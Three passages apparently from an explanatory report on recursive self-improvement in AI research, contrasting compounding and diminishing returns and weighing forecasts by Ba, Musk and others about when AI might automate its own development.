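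For a loop to be recursive, each improvement also has to help with the next. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of work, later ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and progress soon becomes extremely fast. If each requires twice as much work as the last because the easy ideas have been used up, every generation takes 12 months. Much of the disagreement about what happens next is about which effect is stronger.

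Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Sceptics expect a bottleneck to appear. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, pointed to limits on data and compute. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, records that some observers regarded AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubling of progress at one leading laboratory would be a large effect for such a tool, but a single year of data cannot show whether the gains will compound.

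On the strictest reading, Ba's forecast will probably miss its deadline. Within nine and a half weeks, a laboratory would have to let AI choose the problems and check the results, which people had done themselves all year. It could do this privately with an unreleased model, so outsiders might not know by 10 February whether Ba was right. Musk allowed more time. According to TeamDay's *Elon Musk*, he said at a conference in 2026 that AI's improvement of itself was "not yet fully automated" but might be by the end of the year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.
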